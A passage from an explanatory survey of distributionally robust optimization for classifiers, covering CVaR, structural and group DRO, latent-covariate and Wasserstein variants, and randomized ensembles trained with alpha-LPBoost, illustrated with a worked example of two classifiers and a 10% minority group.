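The second scorer has the lower CVaR because its worst mistake is less confident than the first scorer's. This matters partly because neither scorer's confidence can be reduced. If the model could also multiply its scores by any constant, CVaR at α = 0.1 would set the constant to zero and predict 0.5 for every input, which would hardly help anyone who needs labels. ERM would keep the direction of the first scorer. Escaping the collapse helped the minority with F and G, but here it produces a classifier that either is wrong on most inputs or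 predicts 0.5 for all of them. So a difference between the CVaR and ERM solutions is not evidence that CVaR classifies anyone better.

### DRO as ordinary training with other weights

Hu and colleagues prove in Theorem 3, which applies to limited models and finite data, that a stationary point of DRO training, where the gradient is zero, is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss. A loss is steeper than the original loss ℓ if its slope equals the slope of ℓ multiplied by h(ℓ), where h is a non-negative function that never decreases and isn't constant. For example, the exponential loss, exp(−y·s(x)), is steeper than the logistic loss, with h(ℓ) = exp(ℓ).

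The steeper loss comes from the adversary's weights. The gradient of the DRO objective is a weighted average of the examples' gradients, and the adversary never gives a lower weight to an example with a higher loss. With a KL ball, the weights are proportional to exp(ℓ/γ), where γ depends on the radius. With a Pearson ball, they increase linearly with the loss, except that they can't go below zero. If we set h(ℓ) to the weight of an example with loss ℓ at the current parameters, ERM with the steeper loss has the same gradient as DRO at those parameters.

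The theorem covers models with a single real-valued output, including deep networks. If the loss is convex and the model is linear in its parameters, the stationary point is the global optimum of both problems. Hu and colleagues also prove a lemma that, for convex margin losses, the steeper loss is calibrated too, as long as the adversary gives some weight to an example with a margin of zero. KL weights meet this condition because they are always positive. Hu and colleagues conclude that DRO, like ERM, is aimed at the best classifier for the training distribution.

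This result is weaker than the zero-one collapse. Theorem 3 does not imply that DRO and ERM with the same loss reach the same model, and for limited models, two calibrated losses can lead to classifiers with different error rates. We also can't write down the steeper loss in advance, because h depends on the losses at the solution.

*On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing* (Słowik and Bottou, 2022) proves a similar relation for uncertainty sets made up of any finite list of distributions, such as one for each demographic group. At a local minimum of DRO, the average loss has zero gradient under some weighted mixture of these distributions. If no such mixture existed, a small step in some direction would lower the loss under every distribution, and the point wouldn't be a minimum. The result extends to infinite sets under further technical conditions. When the loss is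 convex in the parameters, the DRO solution minimizes the average loss on the mixture, so training on suitably reweighted data would have found it.

For other losses, the same point can be a maximum of the reweighted problem. Słowik and Bottou give two functions of one parameter w, tanh(1 + w) and tanh(1 − w), each with a tiny quadratic term added. The larger of the two is lowest at w = 0, where one function rises and the other falls. Their average has a local maximum there, so gradient descent on the average would move away from the DRO solution. Słowik and Bottou suggest, without proof, that large networks often avoid this problem.

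DRO is still useful despite its equivalence with reweighted training. In an example with a linear classifier, ERM correctly classifies 97% of a majority group and 58% of a minority group, while DRO over the two groups gives 83% and 82%. DRO achieves this by weighting whole groups, whereas an f-divergence ball weights each example according to its loss. Słowik and Bottou stress that the right mixture also depends on choices within the DRO problem, such as constants that account for some groups being harder to predict, so no single rebalanced dataset works for all these choices.

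### Sensitivity to a few extreme examples

Weighting examples by their loss makes training sensitive to outliers. With the logistic loss, an example with a margin of −4 has about twice the gradient with respect to the score as an example with a margin of zero. With the exponential loss, the ratio is about 55. If the first example is mislabeled, training with the exponential loss mostly fits the labeling error. Hu and colleagues argue that for classification this harm outweighs any benefit, since robustness in the surrogate loss need not carry over to the zero-one loss. In regression, where training and testing can use the same loss, a steeper loss can work as intended, but outliers are still a danger.

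CVaR can magnify the effect of bad records by a factor of 1/α. For example, if a model fits all the other data perfectly and the bad records make up less than a tenth of the data, they add ten times as much to CVaR at α = 0.1 as to the average loss. This follows from Mulumudi and colleagues' rule for losses that are mostly zero.

Mulumudi and colleagues argue that CVaR, unlike ERM, can be inherently unstable when losses are heavy-tailed, meaning here that extreme values are common enough to make the variance infinite. They construct two models and a distribution for which changing one training example can change which model CVaR selects. Model A's loss is a random quantity z, which is zero for most examples. Model B's loss is higher by a small constant whenever z is positive, but it is reduced by an amount proportional to the sample size n if z lies between n and 2n. Model A is better under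 the true distribution, but a single example in that range makes B look better on the sample. The probability of drawing a sample where one change can reverse the selection is at least of order n^(1−p)/(log n)², where p, between 1 and 2, describes how heavy the tail is.

The proof does not support the contrast with ERM. Both models have zero loss on more than a fraction 1 − α of the data, so by the same rule CVaR ranks them by average loss, as ERM does. ERM therefore reverses its choice on the same samples as CVaR. Model B's loss also changes with n, so the example doesn't describe two fixed models as the dataset grows.

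The paper's other instability result concerns the threshold θ, which moves little under small changes in the data if enough losses lie near it. The paper also claims that without such losses, an arbitrarily small change can make the threshold jump by a fixed amount. This is too strong as stated, because the theorem assumes a unique threshold, and a unique quantile changes continuously with the distribution. A jump requires a gap in the losses. Suppose a classifier's loss is 0.01 when it is right and 2.3 when it is wrong. At α = 0.1, the threshold is 0.01 if the error rate is 9.9% and 2.3 if it is 10.1%. CVaR rises only from 2.28 to 2.30, so the objective can change little even when the threshold jumps.

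*DORO*, whose COMPAS experiment showed how wrong labels degrade robust training, proposes discarding the highest losses before applying CVaR or χ² DRO. At each training step, the algorithm drops the fraction ε of the batch with the highest current losses and updates the model using the robust objective on the rest. With 100 examples, ε = 0.05 and α = 0.2, it would drop the five highest losses and CVaR would average the next 19. The user chooses ε, which should be at least the true share of outliers. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, this objective still bounds the worst-off group's loss on clean data up to a constant factor. On COMPAS with its original outliers, the method was more accurate and more stable than plain CVaR and χ² DRO. The paper also reports improvements on a large image dataset and a large text dataset.

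Mulumudi and colleagues offer another remedy, which splits the data into blocks, caps the losses, and takes the median of the blocks' estimates. It has strong theoretical guarantees, but they acknowledge that it cannot be implemented directly for models with many parameters.

Discarding high losses can also discard the people the robust objective was meant to help. With the probabilities from the start of this comparison, F's ten highest losses belong to the ten members of the minority. If ε is 0.1, DORO drops all ten when it evaluates F, and the CVaR of the remaining 90 people at α = 0.2 is 0.01. For G, two mistakes remain after DORO drops the ten highest losses, and the CVaR is 0.25. DORO therefore selects F, whereas plain CVaR selected G.

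## Can limiting the adversary to latent groups restore robustness?

Ordinary DRO and CVaR ignore group labels, but when the training data include them, they can be used to restrict the adversary. Hu and colleagues propose an adversary that may change how common each group is, but not the relative weights of examples within a group. In our example, this restriction makes DRO select G over F. In their experiments, it also lowered the worst-case error on most datasets, though it usually reduced ordinary accuracy somewhat. The collapse to ordinary training returns if the groups are too small, or if a very flexible model can tell from the input which group an example belongs to.

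### Shifting whole groups

The proposal treats the data as generated in two steps. A latent category z is drawn from a distribution p(z), then an example is drawn from p(x, y|z), the distribution of inputs and labels within that category. At test time the category frequencies may change from p(z) to some q(z), while p(x, y|z) stays the same. In the running example, the test population may contain a larger share of people from the minority, but they must resemble those in the training data. The assumption fails if, say, a disease begins to cause different symptoms in one group.

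The user has to supply the groups. Hu and colleagues suggest class labels, or finer sub-categories such as types A, B and C of influenza. The user can also group data by time or place of collection, because data gathered under the same conditions will probably become more or less common together.

Since p(x, y|z) doesn't change, the weight on an example is

q(x, y, z)/p(x, y, z) = q(z)/p(z) = w(z),

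which is the same for every member of a category. Write R_z for the average loss in category z, which is its error rate under the zero-one loss. The structural adversarial risk is the largest value of

Σ p(z) w(z) R_z

that the adversary can reach with non-negative weights satisfying Σ p(z) w(z) = 1 and Σ p(z) f(w(z)) ≤ δ. These are the conditions for an f-divergence ball, applied to categories instead of examples.

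With two groups, the adversary chooses only q, the minority's share of the test population. F is wrong about everyone in the minority and nobody else, so its error rate is q. G's error rate is 0.1(1 − q) + 0.3q, or 0.1 + 0.2q, which is lower than F's when q exceeds 12.5%. At δ = 0.5, the adversary can raise q from 10% to 31.2% under the Pearson divergence and to 49.5% under KL.

| | Classifier F | Classifier G |
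| --- | --- | --- |
| Pearson DRO over single examples, δ = 0.5 | 0.312 | 0.350 |
| Pearson DRO over groups, δ = 0.5 | 0.312 | 0.162 |
| KL DRO over single examples, δ = 0.5 | 0.495 | 0.534 |
| KL DRO over groups, δ = 0.5 | 0.495 | 0.199 |

F has the same value in both versions because its mistakes are exactly the examples in the minority group, so the unrestricted adversary was already reweighting that group as a whole. G's value falls by more than half because the adversary can no longer put extra weight on G's mistakes alone.

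### The error rate plus the spread between groups

For the Pearson divergence, the structural risk has a simple formula. Let R be the overall error rate. Because the weights average 1, the adversary's gain over R is

Σ p(z) (w(z) − 1)(R_z − R).

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this sum is at most the square root of Σ p(z)(w(z) − 1)², which the ball limits to √δ, times the standard deviation of the group error rates. The adversary reaches this maximum by moving each weight away from 1 in proportion to R_z − R. So

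structural risk = R + √δ × √(Σ p(z)(R_z − R)²),

as long as no weight becomes negative. For F, the group error rates are 0 and 1, their standard deviation is 0.3, and the formula gives 0.1 + 0.707 × 0.3 = 0.312. For G, the rates are 0.1 and 0.3, the standard deviation is 0.06, and the result is 0.162.

Unrestricted DRO follows the same formula, but with the standard deviation of the losses on single examples. The variance of these losses, e(1 − e), depends only on the error rate e. It is the sum of the variance between groups and the variance within them, and their shares depend on how the mistakes are distributed across groups. All of F's variance of 0.09 is between groups, compared with only 0.0036 of G's 0.1056. The structural risk counts only the variance between groups.

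Hu and colleagues recommend this quantity, computed with the zero-one loss, as a measure of a classifier's robustness. They also treat δ as a setting for how much average accuracy to give up for more even performance across groups. Both terms can be estimated on held-out data, so a user can increase δ until the spread between groups is small enough, or stop sooner if the error rate becomes too high. In the running example, G has the lower structural risk for every Pearson radius above about 0.007, so almost any choice of δ favors G.

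### How training works

Training uses a smooth loss in place of the zero-one loss and repeats three steps:

1. Compute the average loss in each group.
2. Find the adversary's weights for these averages.
3. Multiply each group's gradient by its share of the data and its weight, add the results, and update the model.

Step 3 can treat the weights as constants because, by Danskin's theorem, the gradient of the maximum over the weights equals the gradient of the objective with the weights fixed at their maximizing values.

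As with single examples, the KL weights are proportional to exp(R_z/γ), where R_z is now the group's average smooth loss. A binary search finds the γ that uses up the radius. The Pearson weight is

w(z) = 1 + √δ (R_z − R)/s,

where s is the standard deviation of the group losses. Both calculations handle one number per group, so they add almost nothing to the cost of training.

With two groups, the weights don't depend on how far apart the losses are. If the minority has the higher loss, the Pearson divergence gives each of its members a weight of 3.12 and everyone else 0.76, while the KL divergence gives 4.95 and 0.56. Hu and colleagues note that the KL adversary tends to put large weights on a few small groups, whereas the Pearson divergence's quadratic penalty limits such weights. They suggest choosing between the two based on how concentrated the shift is expected to be.

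The Pearson formula can produce negative weights. Hu and colleagues drop the condition that rules them out, because weights rarely become negative when the radius δ is small. But if a 10% minority has a lower loss than the majority, the formula at δ = 0.5 gives its members a weight of −1.12, and the training step would then push their loss up. With two groups, this can happen whenever δ is above p/(1 − p), where p is the smaller group's share. For a 10% group, that limit is only 0.11. Setting the negative weight to zero and rescaling the other avoids the problem.

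Hu and colleagues also prove that the trained model approaches the best model for the true distribution as the sample grows. For models that are linear in their parameters, and under some conditions on the loss and the regularization, the error in the parameters shrinks at least as fast as N^(−1/4), where N is the number of examples. The usual rate is N^(−1/2), so halving the guaranteed error takes sixteen times as much data instead of four. The rate is slower because the group shares also have to be estimated. A small error in them changes the set of weights the adversary can choose from, and the proof bounds the resulting change in the adversary's best weights only by the square root of that error. Hu and colleagues say that a proof for one particular divergence might recover the usual rate.

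### What the 2018 experiments found

Hu and colleagues compared ERM, DRO over single examples and structural DRO on eight datasets, using linear models trained with cross-entropy. In one set of tests, the groups were the class labels. In another, on four of the datasets, they merged the original classes into broader ones and used the original classes as the groups. For example, the model had to tell odd digits from even ones, and the groups were the ten digits. They set the radius to 0.5 throughout and averaged the results over 50 random train-test splits. The table shows some of the results for the KL divergence, in percent.

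| Dataset and groups | Error rate: ERM | Error rate: DRO | Error rate: structural DRO | Structural risk: ERM | Structural risk: DRO | Structural risk: structural DRO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| adult, classes | 15.3 | 15.4 | 18.7 | 30.4 | 30.4 | 19.1 |
| blood, classes | 22.4 | 26.7 | 33.4 | 62.3 | 53.5 | 36.7 |
| letter, classes | 14.3 | 15.2 | 19.3 | 36.6 | 34.7 | 22.5 |
| satimage, classes | 25.2 | 30.8 | 32.2 | 39.5 | 47.9 | 39.6 |
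| mnist, sub-categories | 13.3 | 13.7 | 17.3 | 22.6 | 23.2 | 19.9 |
| letter, sub-categories | 17.5 | 28.0 | 34.2 | 52.1 | 60.1 | 43.0 |
| satimage, sub-categories | 36.4 | 44.2 | 40.7 | 62.1 | 66.2 | 50.5 |

Structural DRO had a lower structural risk than ERM in eleven of the twelve comparisons and tied with it in the other, satimage with class groups. On adult, a dataset of census records, structural DRO lowered the structural risk from 30.4% to 19.1% but raised the ordinary error rate from 15.3% to 18.7%. Its structural risk and ordinary error rate were therefore almost equal, which by the decomposition means that the model was wrong about equally often in both classes.

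The increase in ordinary error varied a lot. On letter with sub-categories, structural DRO reduced structural risk by nine points but nearly doubled the ordinary error rate, from 17.5% to 34.2%. On satimage with sub-categories, it reduced structural risk by a large amount, but only to 50.5%. This is slightly worse than flipping a coin between the two labels, which would give an error rate of 50% in every group and so a structural risk of 50%.

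These tests used the same groups, divergence and radius for training and scoring. They show that the method can reduce the quantity it is designed to reduce, which wasn't guaranteed because training used a smooth loss and scoring used the zero-one loss. They don't show that real shifts follow the chosen groups. The Pearson results were similar but with smaller gains, and there was one exception. On letter with sub-categories, structural DRO had a higher error rate than ERM (23.1% against 17.4%) and a higher structural risk (38.9% against 38.0%). Its structural risk measured in cross-entropy was lower (0.66 against 0.74), so training had improved the smooth loss without improving the predicted labels.

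DRO over single examples had a higher error rate and a higher structural risk than ERM in nine of the twelve KL comparisons. Hu and colleagues suspect sensitivity to outliers, but their cross-entropy results suggest another cause on some datasets. On blood and on fourclass, another small dataset with two classes, DRO's average loss and its worst-case loss over the KL ball were both 0.69. The two can match only if nearly all examples have the same loss, and 0.69 is log 2, the loss of a forecast of 0.5. In these runs, DRO over single examples had apparently learned to forecast about 0.5 for nearly every example, as expected from the analysis of CVaR with the logistic loss.

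### How much depends on the choice of groups

Depending on the grouping, structural DRO can range from ERM to unrestricted DRO. With a single group, the only permitted weight is 1, so structural DRO is ERM. With one group per example, the adversary is as free as in unrestricted DRO, and the collapse to ERM returns. Less extreme groupings can also be useless.

If the groups are unrelated to the mistakes, the classifier with the fewest errors again has the lowest structural risk. If the 100 people are divided at random into ten groups of ten, some groups will contain more mistakes than others by chance, but the expected variance between the groups' error rates is about e(1 − e)/11, which depends only on the overall error rate e. At δ = 0.5 the Pearson structural risk is then about 0.16 for F and 0.19 for G. A sensible-looking grouping can have the same effect. If the groups are two cities with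 45 majority members and 5 minority members each, F is wrong about 10% of the people in both, and no shift between the cities can raise its error rate. Structural DRO over cities protects against people moving from one city to the other, but not against the minority growing within both.

Protecting a particular group therefore requires knowing which group it is and having enough examples to measure its error rate. In a group of three people, one mistake is an error rate of 33%, and the adversary will respond to that rate even if it is due to chance.

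### If the input reveals the group

Even the right groups can make no difference if the model is flexible enough. This follows from the definitions, though Hu and colleagues don't discuss it. Suppose the input x determines the group, for example because x includes the person's age and the groups are age bands. The Bayes classifier makes the best prediction for each input, so it has the lowest possible error rate in every group, and therefore under any reweighting of the groups. If the model can represent any decision rule, the Bayes classifier minimizes both the structural risk and the ordinary error rate, so the collapse that Hu and colleagues proved for unrestricted DRO also occurs here.

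The same argument applies to cross-entropy, because the true label probabilities minimize the average loss at every input and therefore in every group. Structural DRO and ERM then have the same solution, except possibly in groups that the adversary gives no weight.

For example, if the input shows who belongs to the minority, a flexible model could use F for the majority and G for the minority. This combination makes only three mistakes, all in the minority, so ERM would select it over both F and G. F and G conflict only because the model can't combine them. The 2018 experiments used only linear models, which make such conflicts common, so a large neural network might not show gains of the same size.

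If the input doesn't determine the group, the best label can change with the group shares. Suppose majority and minority members with the same input usually have opposite labels. The better prediction is then the usual label of whichever group is more common for that input, so a shift in the shares can reverse it. Even an unrestricted model can't reduce errors on one group for that input without increasing them on the other.

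### Class labels as groups

Class labels are usually groups of this second kind. Unless x determines the label, it doesn't determine the group. For two classes labeled 0 and 1, Xu, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *Class-Weighted Classification*, work out the best decision rule when mistakes on class 0 have weight q₀ and mistakes on class 1 have weight q₁. It predicts 1 when the probability of label 1, given the input, is above

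q₀/(q₀ + q₁).

With equal weights, the threshold is 0.5, as for the Bayes classifier. If label 1 makes up 20% of the data and the weights balance the two classes, the threshold is 0.2. So changing the class weights changes the predicted labels even for an unrestricted model.

Structural DRO over classes can therefore escape the collapse without any limit on the model. In one example, half the population has input a, for which label 1 has probability 0.4, and the other half has input b, for which label 1 never occurs. The Bayes classifier always predicts 0, so it is wrong 20% of the time and misses every case of label 1. A second classifier, which predicts 1 only for input a, is wrong 30% of the time. It catches every case of label 1 but misclassifies 37.5% of the people with label 0. At a Pearson radius of 0.5, the structural risk is 0.483 for the Bayes classifier and 0.375 for the second,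 so structural DRO favors the second classifier despite its higher overall error. Many doctors would make the same choice if label 1 stood for a rare cancer.

Xu and colleagues minimize the worst case over many weightings instead of choosing one, because a classifier tuned for one pair of weights loses accuracy when judged under another. The drop occurs on inputs whose label probability lies between the two thresholds. More training data doesn't remove this drop, since it comes from using the wrong threshold and not from estimation error.

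One version, label CVaR, caps the weight on each class at 1/α, as ordinary CVaR caps the weight on each example. In our example with a majority and a minority, setting α = 0.2 lets the minority's share of the total weight rise to half. Label CVaR is then 0.5 for F and 0.2 for G, whereas CVaR over single examples was 0.5 and 0.6. Another version lets the user set a different cap for each class. For both versions, the error bounds that Xu and colleagues prove get looser as a class gets rarer, because there are fewer examples to learn from.

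### Group DRO

The most common objective over known groups does away with the radius. Group DRO minimizes

max over z of R_z,

the average loss in whichever group has the highest. With the zero-one loss this is the worst-group error, 1 for F and 0.3 for G. Allowing the adversary to mix the groups would change nothing, because a weighted average of group losses is never above the largest of them.

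Structural DRO becomes Group DRO once the radius is large enough for the adversary to shift the whole population into any single group. For the 10% minority, this is the radius at which DRO over single examples reached its maximum of 1 for both F and G. When the adversary can only reweight groups, the objective can reach 1 only if the classifier is wrong about everyone in some group, as F is.

Group DRO scores a classifier only by its error on the worst group, so it doesn't distinguish between classifiers that differ only on other groups. If one group's labels are so noisy that no classifier can get below 30% error on it, a classifier with 30% error there and none elsewhere has the same Group DRO value as one with 30% error there and 29% in every other group. The structural risk at a moderate radius is lower for the first classifier because it also depends on the average error. Group DRO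 also treats a group of 20 people the same as one of 20,000, which is sometimes intended but makes the result depend on very few examples. When a network has already fitted every training example in every group, there is little training error left for Group DRO to reduce.

### When nobody recorded the groups

Often the groups are unknown, and privacy rules may prevent anyone from recording them. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) gives the example of lenders in the United States, who generally may not ask loan applicants about their race. The paper keeps part of the structural assumption without specifying any groups. The adversary may change how common each input is but not the label probabilities for a given input. The test population can be any part of the training population that makes up at least a fraction α₀ of it, provided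 that membership depends only on the input.

The resulting objective is CVaR at level α₀ again, but taken over the expected loss at each input,

R(x) = E[ℓ(h(x), y) | x],

instead of the loss on each example. The difference lies in how it treats chance. If labels are wrong at random 10% of the time, ordinary CVaR at α = 0.1 collects exactly the wrongly labeled examples, and even the best classifier scores 1. For the new objective, that classifier has an expected loss of 0.1 at every input and a value of 0.1. Duchi and colleagues describe ordinary CVaR as guarding groups with a high observed loss, which may be mere noise, where it should guard groups with a high expected loss.

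This alone does little to prevent the collapse, though. Duchi and colleagues point out that the two objectives are equal when the input determines the label. With zero-one loss, R(x) is then 0 or 1, so the objective depends only on the error rate. The same is true if there are two labels and every input has the same noise rate. With 10% noise, R(x) is 0.1 where the classifier predicts the more likely label and 0.9 where it doesn't, and the error rate determines how common each value is. Using an unrestricted model doesn't avoid the collapse either, because the Bayes classifier has the lowest R(x) at every input.

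Limiting how sharply the adversary's weights can vary between similar inputs helps more. In practice, we need such a limit anyway. When several people label the same input, we can estimate R(x) from their answers, but if each input is a different person, we have only one label for each. Duchi and colleagues therefore consider adversaries that choose their weights from a restricted class of functions of x, such as smooth ones, which lets us pool information from neighboring inputs.

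A smooth adversary can put extra weight on a region of inputs, but not on one mistake among many correct predictions. Suppose the minority's inputs form one cluster and the majority's another, and the adversary must weight everyone in a cluster equally. It then has the same options as if the data included group labels, and CVaR at α = 0.2 is 0.5 for F and 0.2 for G. If the minority's inputs are scattered among the majority's, smoothness does not help the minority.

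A limited adversary may also miss the worst group, so its objective can be too low to serve as a guarantee. To get one, Duchi and colleagues replace the average excess in the CVaR formula by a power mean, which is never smaller:

min over θ ≥ 0 of { θ + (E[(R(x) − θ)+^k])^(1/k) / α₀ }.

With k = 1 this bound is the CVaR of R(x), and a larger k makes the bound more conservative. If R(x) is smooth enough, a model trained on an estimate of the bound comes within an error of order n^(−(k−1)/(d+1)) of the best value, where d is the number of input features. This rate is very slow: with ten features and k = 2, halving the guaranteed error takes about two thousand times as much data. Duchi and colleagues found that the method did much better than the guarantee in practice. They report that when predicting word similarity, wine quality and reoffending, its models did well on groups not identified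 in training.

One can also choose which features the adversary may use. To protect regions of the world, for example, one could let it reweight only by location, which is close to structural DRO with places as groups. The problem is harder if label probabilities differ between groups for the same input. Duchi and colleagues give the example of predicting reoffending from the type of crime, where unmeasured factors such as income or neighborhood may affect the outcome and differ by race. They extend the method to such cases, but the quality of its bound depends on how strongly these factors affect the outcome.

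Another way to limit the adversary is to make it a second model, trained against the classifier to find examples the classifier gets wrong. The model's size and inputs then limit the adversary in place of the smoothness condition. If the model is flexible enough and receives the labels, it can learn to pick out individual mistakes, which brings back unrestricted DRO. But a model that is too simple may be unable to represent the group that needs protection.

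### Changing the labels or moving the inputs

Instead of reweighting the data, an adversary can change how labels depend on inputs. Farnia and Tse (2016) study this kind of adversary in *A Minimax Approach to Supervised Learning*. They fix the distribution of inputs to the one in the data and require certain averages of products between inputs and labels to stay close to their values in the data. Because this adversary can't concentrate on a classifier's mistakes, the collapse proof doesn't apply. With the zero-one loss, the best response is a linear rule that sometimes picks a label at random. Finding it is a convex problem, whereas finding the deterministic linear rule with the fewest training errors is NP-hard.

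A Wasserstein ball lets the adversary move inputs, at a cost equal to the share of data moved times the distance. Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2020), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, analyze this for the zero-one loss. The cheapest way to create a new mistake is to push the correctly classified point nearest to the decision boundary across it. For a small radius ε, the worst-case error rate is therefore

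e + ε/d,

where d is that point's distance to the boundary. With 100 equally weighted examples and ε = 0.001, this adds 0.01 to the error rate if d is 0.1 and only 0.002 if d is 0.5. For small enough ε, the objective selects, among the classifiers with the fewest training errors, the one with the widest margin. For large ε, Ho-Nguyen and Wright show that it maximizes the average distance to the boundary over the fraction of points that lie closest to it, which is CVaR applied to distances. So two classifiers with the same error rate can have different values, unlike with an f-divergence ball. The difference depends on geometry, however, and not on group membership. At a small radius this objective would still choose F over G, because F makes fewer mistakes.

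## How does an ensemble of candidate classifiers lower tail risk?

Zhai and colleagues change the classifier instead of limiting the adversary. They train several models and draw one at random for each prediction, so the expected loss on an example can fall between zero and one. Mixing models can lower CVaR if they make mistakes on different examples and those examples together make up more than a fraction α of the data. Mixing spreads the risk of an error over more people, which may or may not help a particular minority.

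### From zeros and ones to fractions

Suppose there are T trained models, called base models, and the randomized classifier uses model s with probability λₛ. Write ℓᵢₛ for the zero-one loss of model s on example i. The expected loss on that example is

Lᵢ = Σ λₛ ℓᵢₛ,

where the sum runs over the models. This is the total probability of the models that get the example wrong. CVaR is now the average of these expected losses over the worst fraction α of examples.

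Zhai and colleagues give an example with five models that are each 90% accurate and make their mistakes on different examples. Each model alone has a CVaR of 1 at α = 0.1, because its mistakes make up the worst tenth of the examples. An ensemble that picks among the five with equal probability has an expected loss of 0.2 on half of the examples and zero on the rest, so its CVaR is 0.2, while its error rate is still 10%. With ten such models, every example would have an expected loss of 0.1, and CVaR would be 0.1 at every level. No classifier with a 10% error rate can have a lower CVaR, because CVaR is never below the average loss.

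In Proposition 2, Zhai and colleagues prove that a randomized classifier's CVaR is at most that of a deterministic classifier with the same error rate e. The randomized classifier's CVaR can't exceed 1, because no expected loss does. It also can't exceed e/α, because the expected losses on the n examples add up to en and no example has a weight above 1/(αn). The deterministic classifier's CVaR equals the smaller of these two limits.

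The proposition allows the two values to be equal. The randomized classifier has a strictly lower CVaR exactly when

- more than a fraction α of the examples have an expected loss above 0, and
- less than a fraction α have an expected loss of 1.

If the first condition fails, every possible error fits inside the tail, so CVaR is e/α. If the second fails, the tail can consist entirely of examples that every model gets wrong, so CVaR is 1.

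### Mixing F and G

In the example with 100 people, F misclassifies all ten members of the minority, and G misclassifies three of them and nine members of the majority. An equal mix of the two therefore has an expected loss of 1 on the three people both misclassify and 0.5 on sixteen others, made up of the seven minority members only F misclassifies and the nine majority members only G misclassifies.

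| CVaR | F alone | G alone | Equal mix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| α = 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| α = 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.65 |
| α = 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| α = 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

At α = 0.1, the worst ten people for the mix are the three whom both models misclassify and any seven of the sixteen whom only one model misclassifies, so CVaR is (3 + 3.5)/10 = 0.65. No other mix of F and G has a lower CVaR, because more weight on F raises the expected loss of the seven minority members and more weight on G raises that of the nine majority members.

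At α = 0.2, mixing does not lower CVaR. Only 19 people have any chance of an error, and the tail holds 20, so CVaR is the expected number of errors divided by 20. F makes the fewest errors, so it gets all the weight, as in ordinary training. The equal mix is best for any α between 0.03 and 0.17. Above 0.17, F alone is best, and at 0.03 or below, every mix has a CVaR of 1.

The mix misclassifies 65% of the minority on average, compared with 30% for G alone. Mixing lowered the highest error rate for any group of ten people from 100% to 65%. It did not produce the best classifier for the minority, because CVaR ignores group membership. Group DRO would put all the weight on G.

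A mix's CVaR is never above the weighted average of its members' CVaRs, because the adversary has to choose one set of weights for all the models instead of a separate set for each. At α = 0.2 the two are equal, since the mix's CVaR of 0.55 is halfway between its members' CVaRs of 0.50 and 0.60. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) considers a similar question for an adversary who alters inputs, and its bounds imply that a randomized ensemble does no worse than its worst member. An ensemble that averages the models' scores has no such guarantee, even if each model is robust on its own.

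### Two linear programs

To find the best probabilities λ, Zhai and colleagues adapt a boosting algorithm called LPBoost. Boosting is a family of methods that combine many simple classifiers into a more accurate one. Their version, α-LPBoost, chooses λ and a number ρ to maximize

ρ − (1/(αn)) Σ (ρ − 1 + Lᵢ)+,

where the λₛ are non-negative and add up to 1. Substituting θ = 1 − ρ turns this expression into

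1 − { θ + (1/(αn)) Σ (Lᵢ − θ)+ }.

Minimizing the part in braces over θ gives CVaR. Maximizing over ρ therefore gives one minus the CVaR of the mix, and maximizing over λ as well gives one minus the lowest CVaR that any mix of the models can reach. Replacing each positive part with a new variable ψᵢ that must be at least 0 and at least ρ − 1 + Lᵢ makes the problem linear, so a standard solver can find the optimum.

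Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value. Here the dual chooses a weight wᵢ for each example and a number γ. It minimizes γ subject to three conditions:

- Σ wᵢ ℓᵢₛ ≥ 1 − γ for every model s,
- Σ wᵢ = 1,
- 0 ≤ wᵢ ≤ 1/(αn) for every i.

The first condition requires every model to have a weighted error of at least 1 − γ. Minimizing γ therefore means finding the weights that make even the best model's weighted error as large as possible. The last two conditions are the limits that CVaR places on the adversary. Since both programs have the same optimum, the best model's weighted error under these weights equals the lowest CVaR of any mix.

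With F and G at α = 0.1, the adversary can put a weight of 0.1 on each of the three people whom both misclassify. It then spreads half of the remaining 0.7 over F's other mistakes and half over G's. Each model has a weighted error of 0.3 + 0.35 = 0.65, which equals the CVaR of the equal mix.

The example also shows why randomization matters. A learner who must pick F or G before the adversary moves faces a loss of 1. Picking after seeing the adversary's weights would reduce that to at most 0.65, and mixing F and G achieves 0.65 even when the learner moves first. *Responsible AI (RAI) Games and Ensembles* (Gupta, Suggala and colleagues, 2023) extends this to any convex, closed and bounded set of weights, which includes f-divergence balls as well as CVaR. For a Pearson ball of radius 0.5, the equal mix has a DRO value of 0.280, against 0.312 for F and 0.350 for G. Mixing did not improve CVaR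 at α = 0.2, so whether it helps can depend on the robust objective.

LPBoost had a different aim. *Boosting Revisited* (Akkerman, Ferry et al., 2025) traces it to a 1998 linear program by Grove and Schuurmans that maximizes the smallest margin on any training example. An example's margin is the weight of the models that vote for its correct label minus the weight of those that vote against it. With two labels, the margin equals 1 − 2Lᵢ, so maximizing the smallest margin is the same as minimizing the highest expected loss, which is CVaR with a tail of one example.

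This first program gave unstable results in practice. LPBoost, which Demiriz and colleagues published in 2002, lets some examples fall below the target margin with a penalty, which corresponds to a larger tail. It usually outputs a weighted vote. Zhai and colleagues solve the same kind of program but use λ as the probabilities for drawing a classifier at random.

### Training the ensemble

Finding the best mix of existing models is only part of the method, which also has to produce models worth mixing. Training repeats the first two of these steps T times and then takes the third:

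1. Choose weights for the training examples based on the mistakes of the models so far.
2. Train a new model to have a low error under these weights and add it to the collection.
3. Choose λ by solving the first linear program on held-out validation data.

In α-LPBoost, the weights in step 1 come from the dual program. Suppose α is 0.1 and the first model is F. The adversary then puts a weight of 0.1 on each member of the minority and zero on everyone else. If training with these weights produces G, G's weighted error is 0.3. With both F and G in the collection, the adversary spreads its weights over both models' mistakes.

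Suppose the third model, H, is wrong about twelve people in the majority whom F and G both classify correctly. These twelve people have zero weight, so H's weighted error is zero. An equal mix of all three models has a CVaR of 0.43 at α = 0.1, down from 0.65 for the mix of F and G. H's overall error rate is 12%, no lower than G's, but adding H improves the ensemble because H correctly classifies the people F or G gets wrong.

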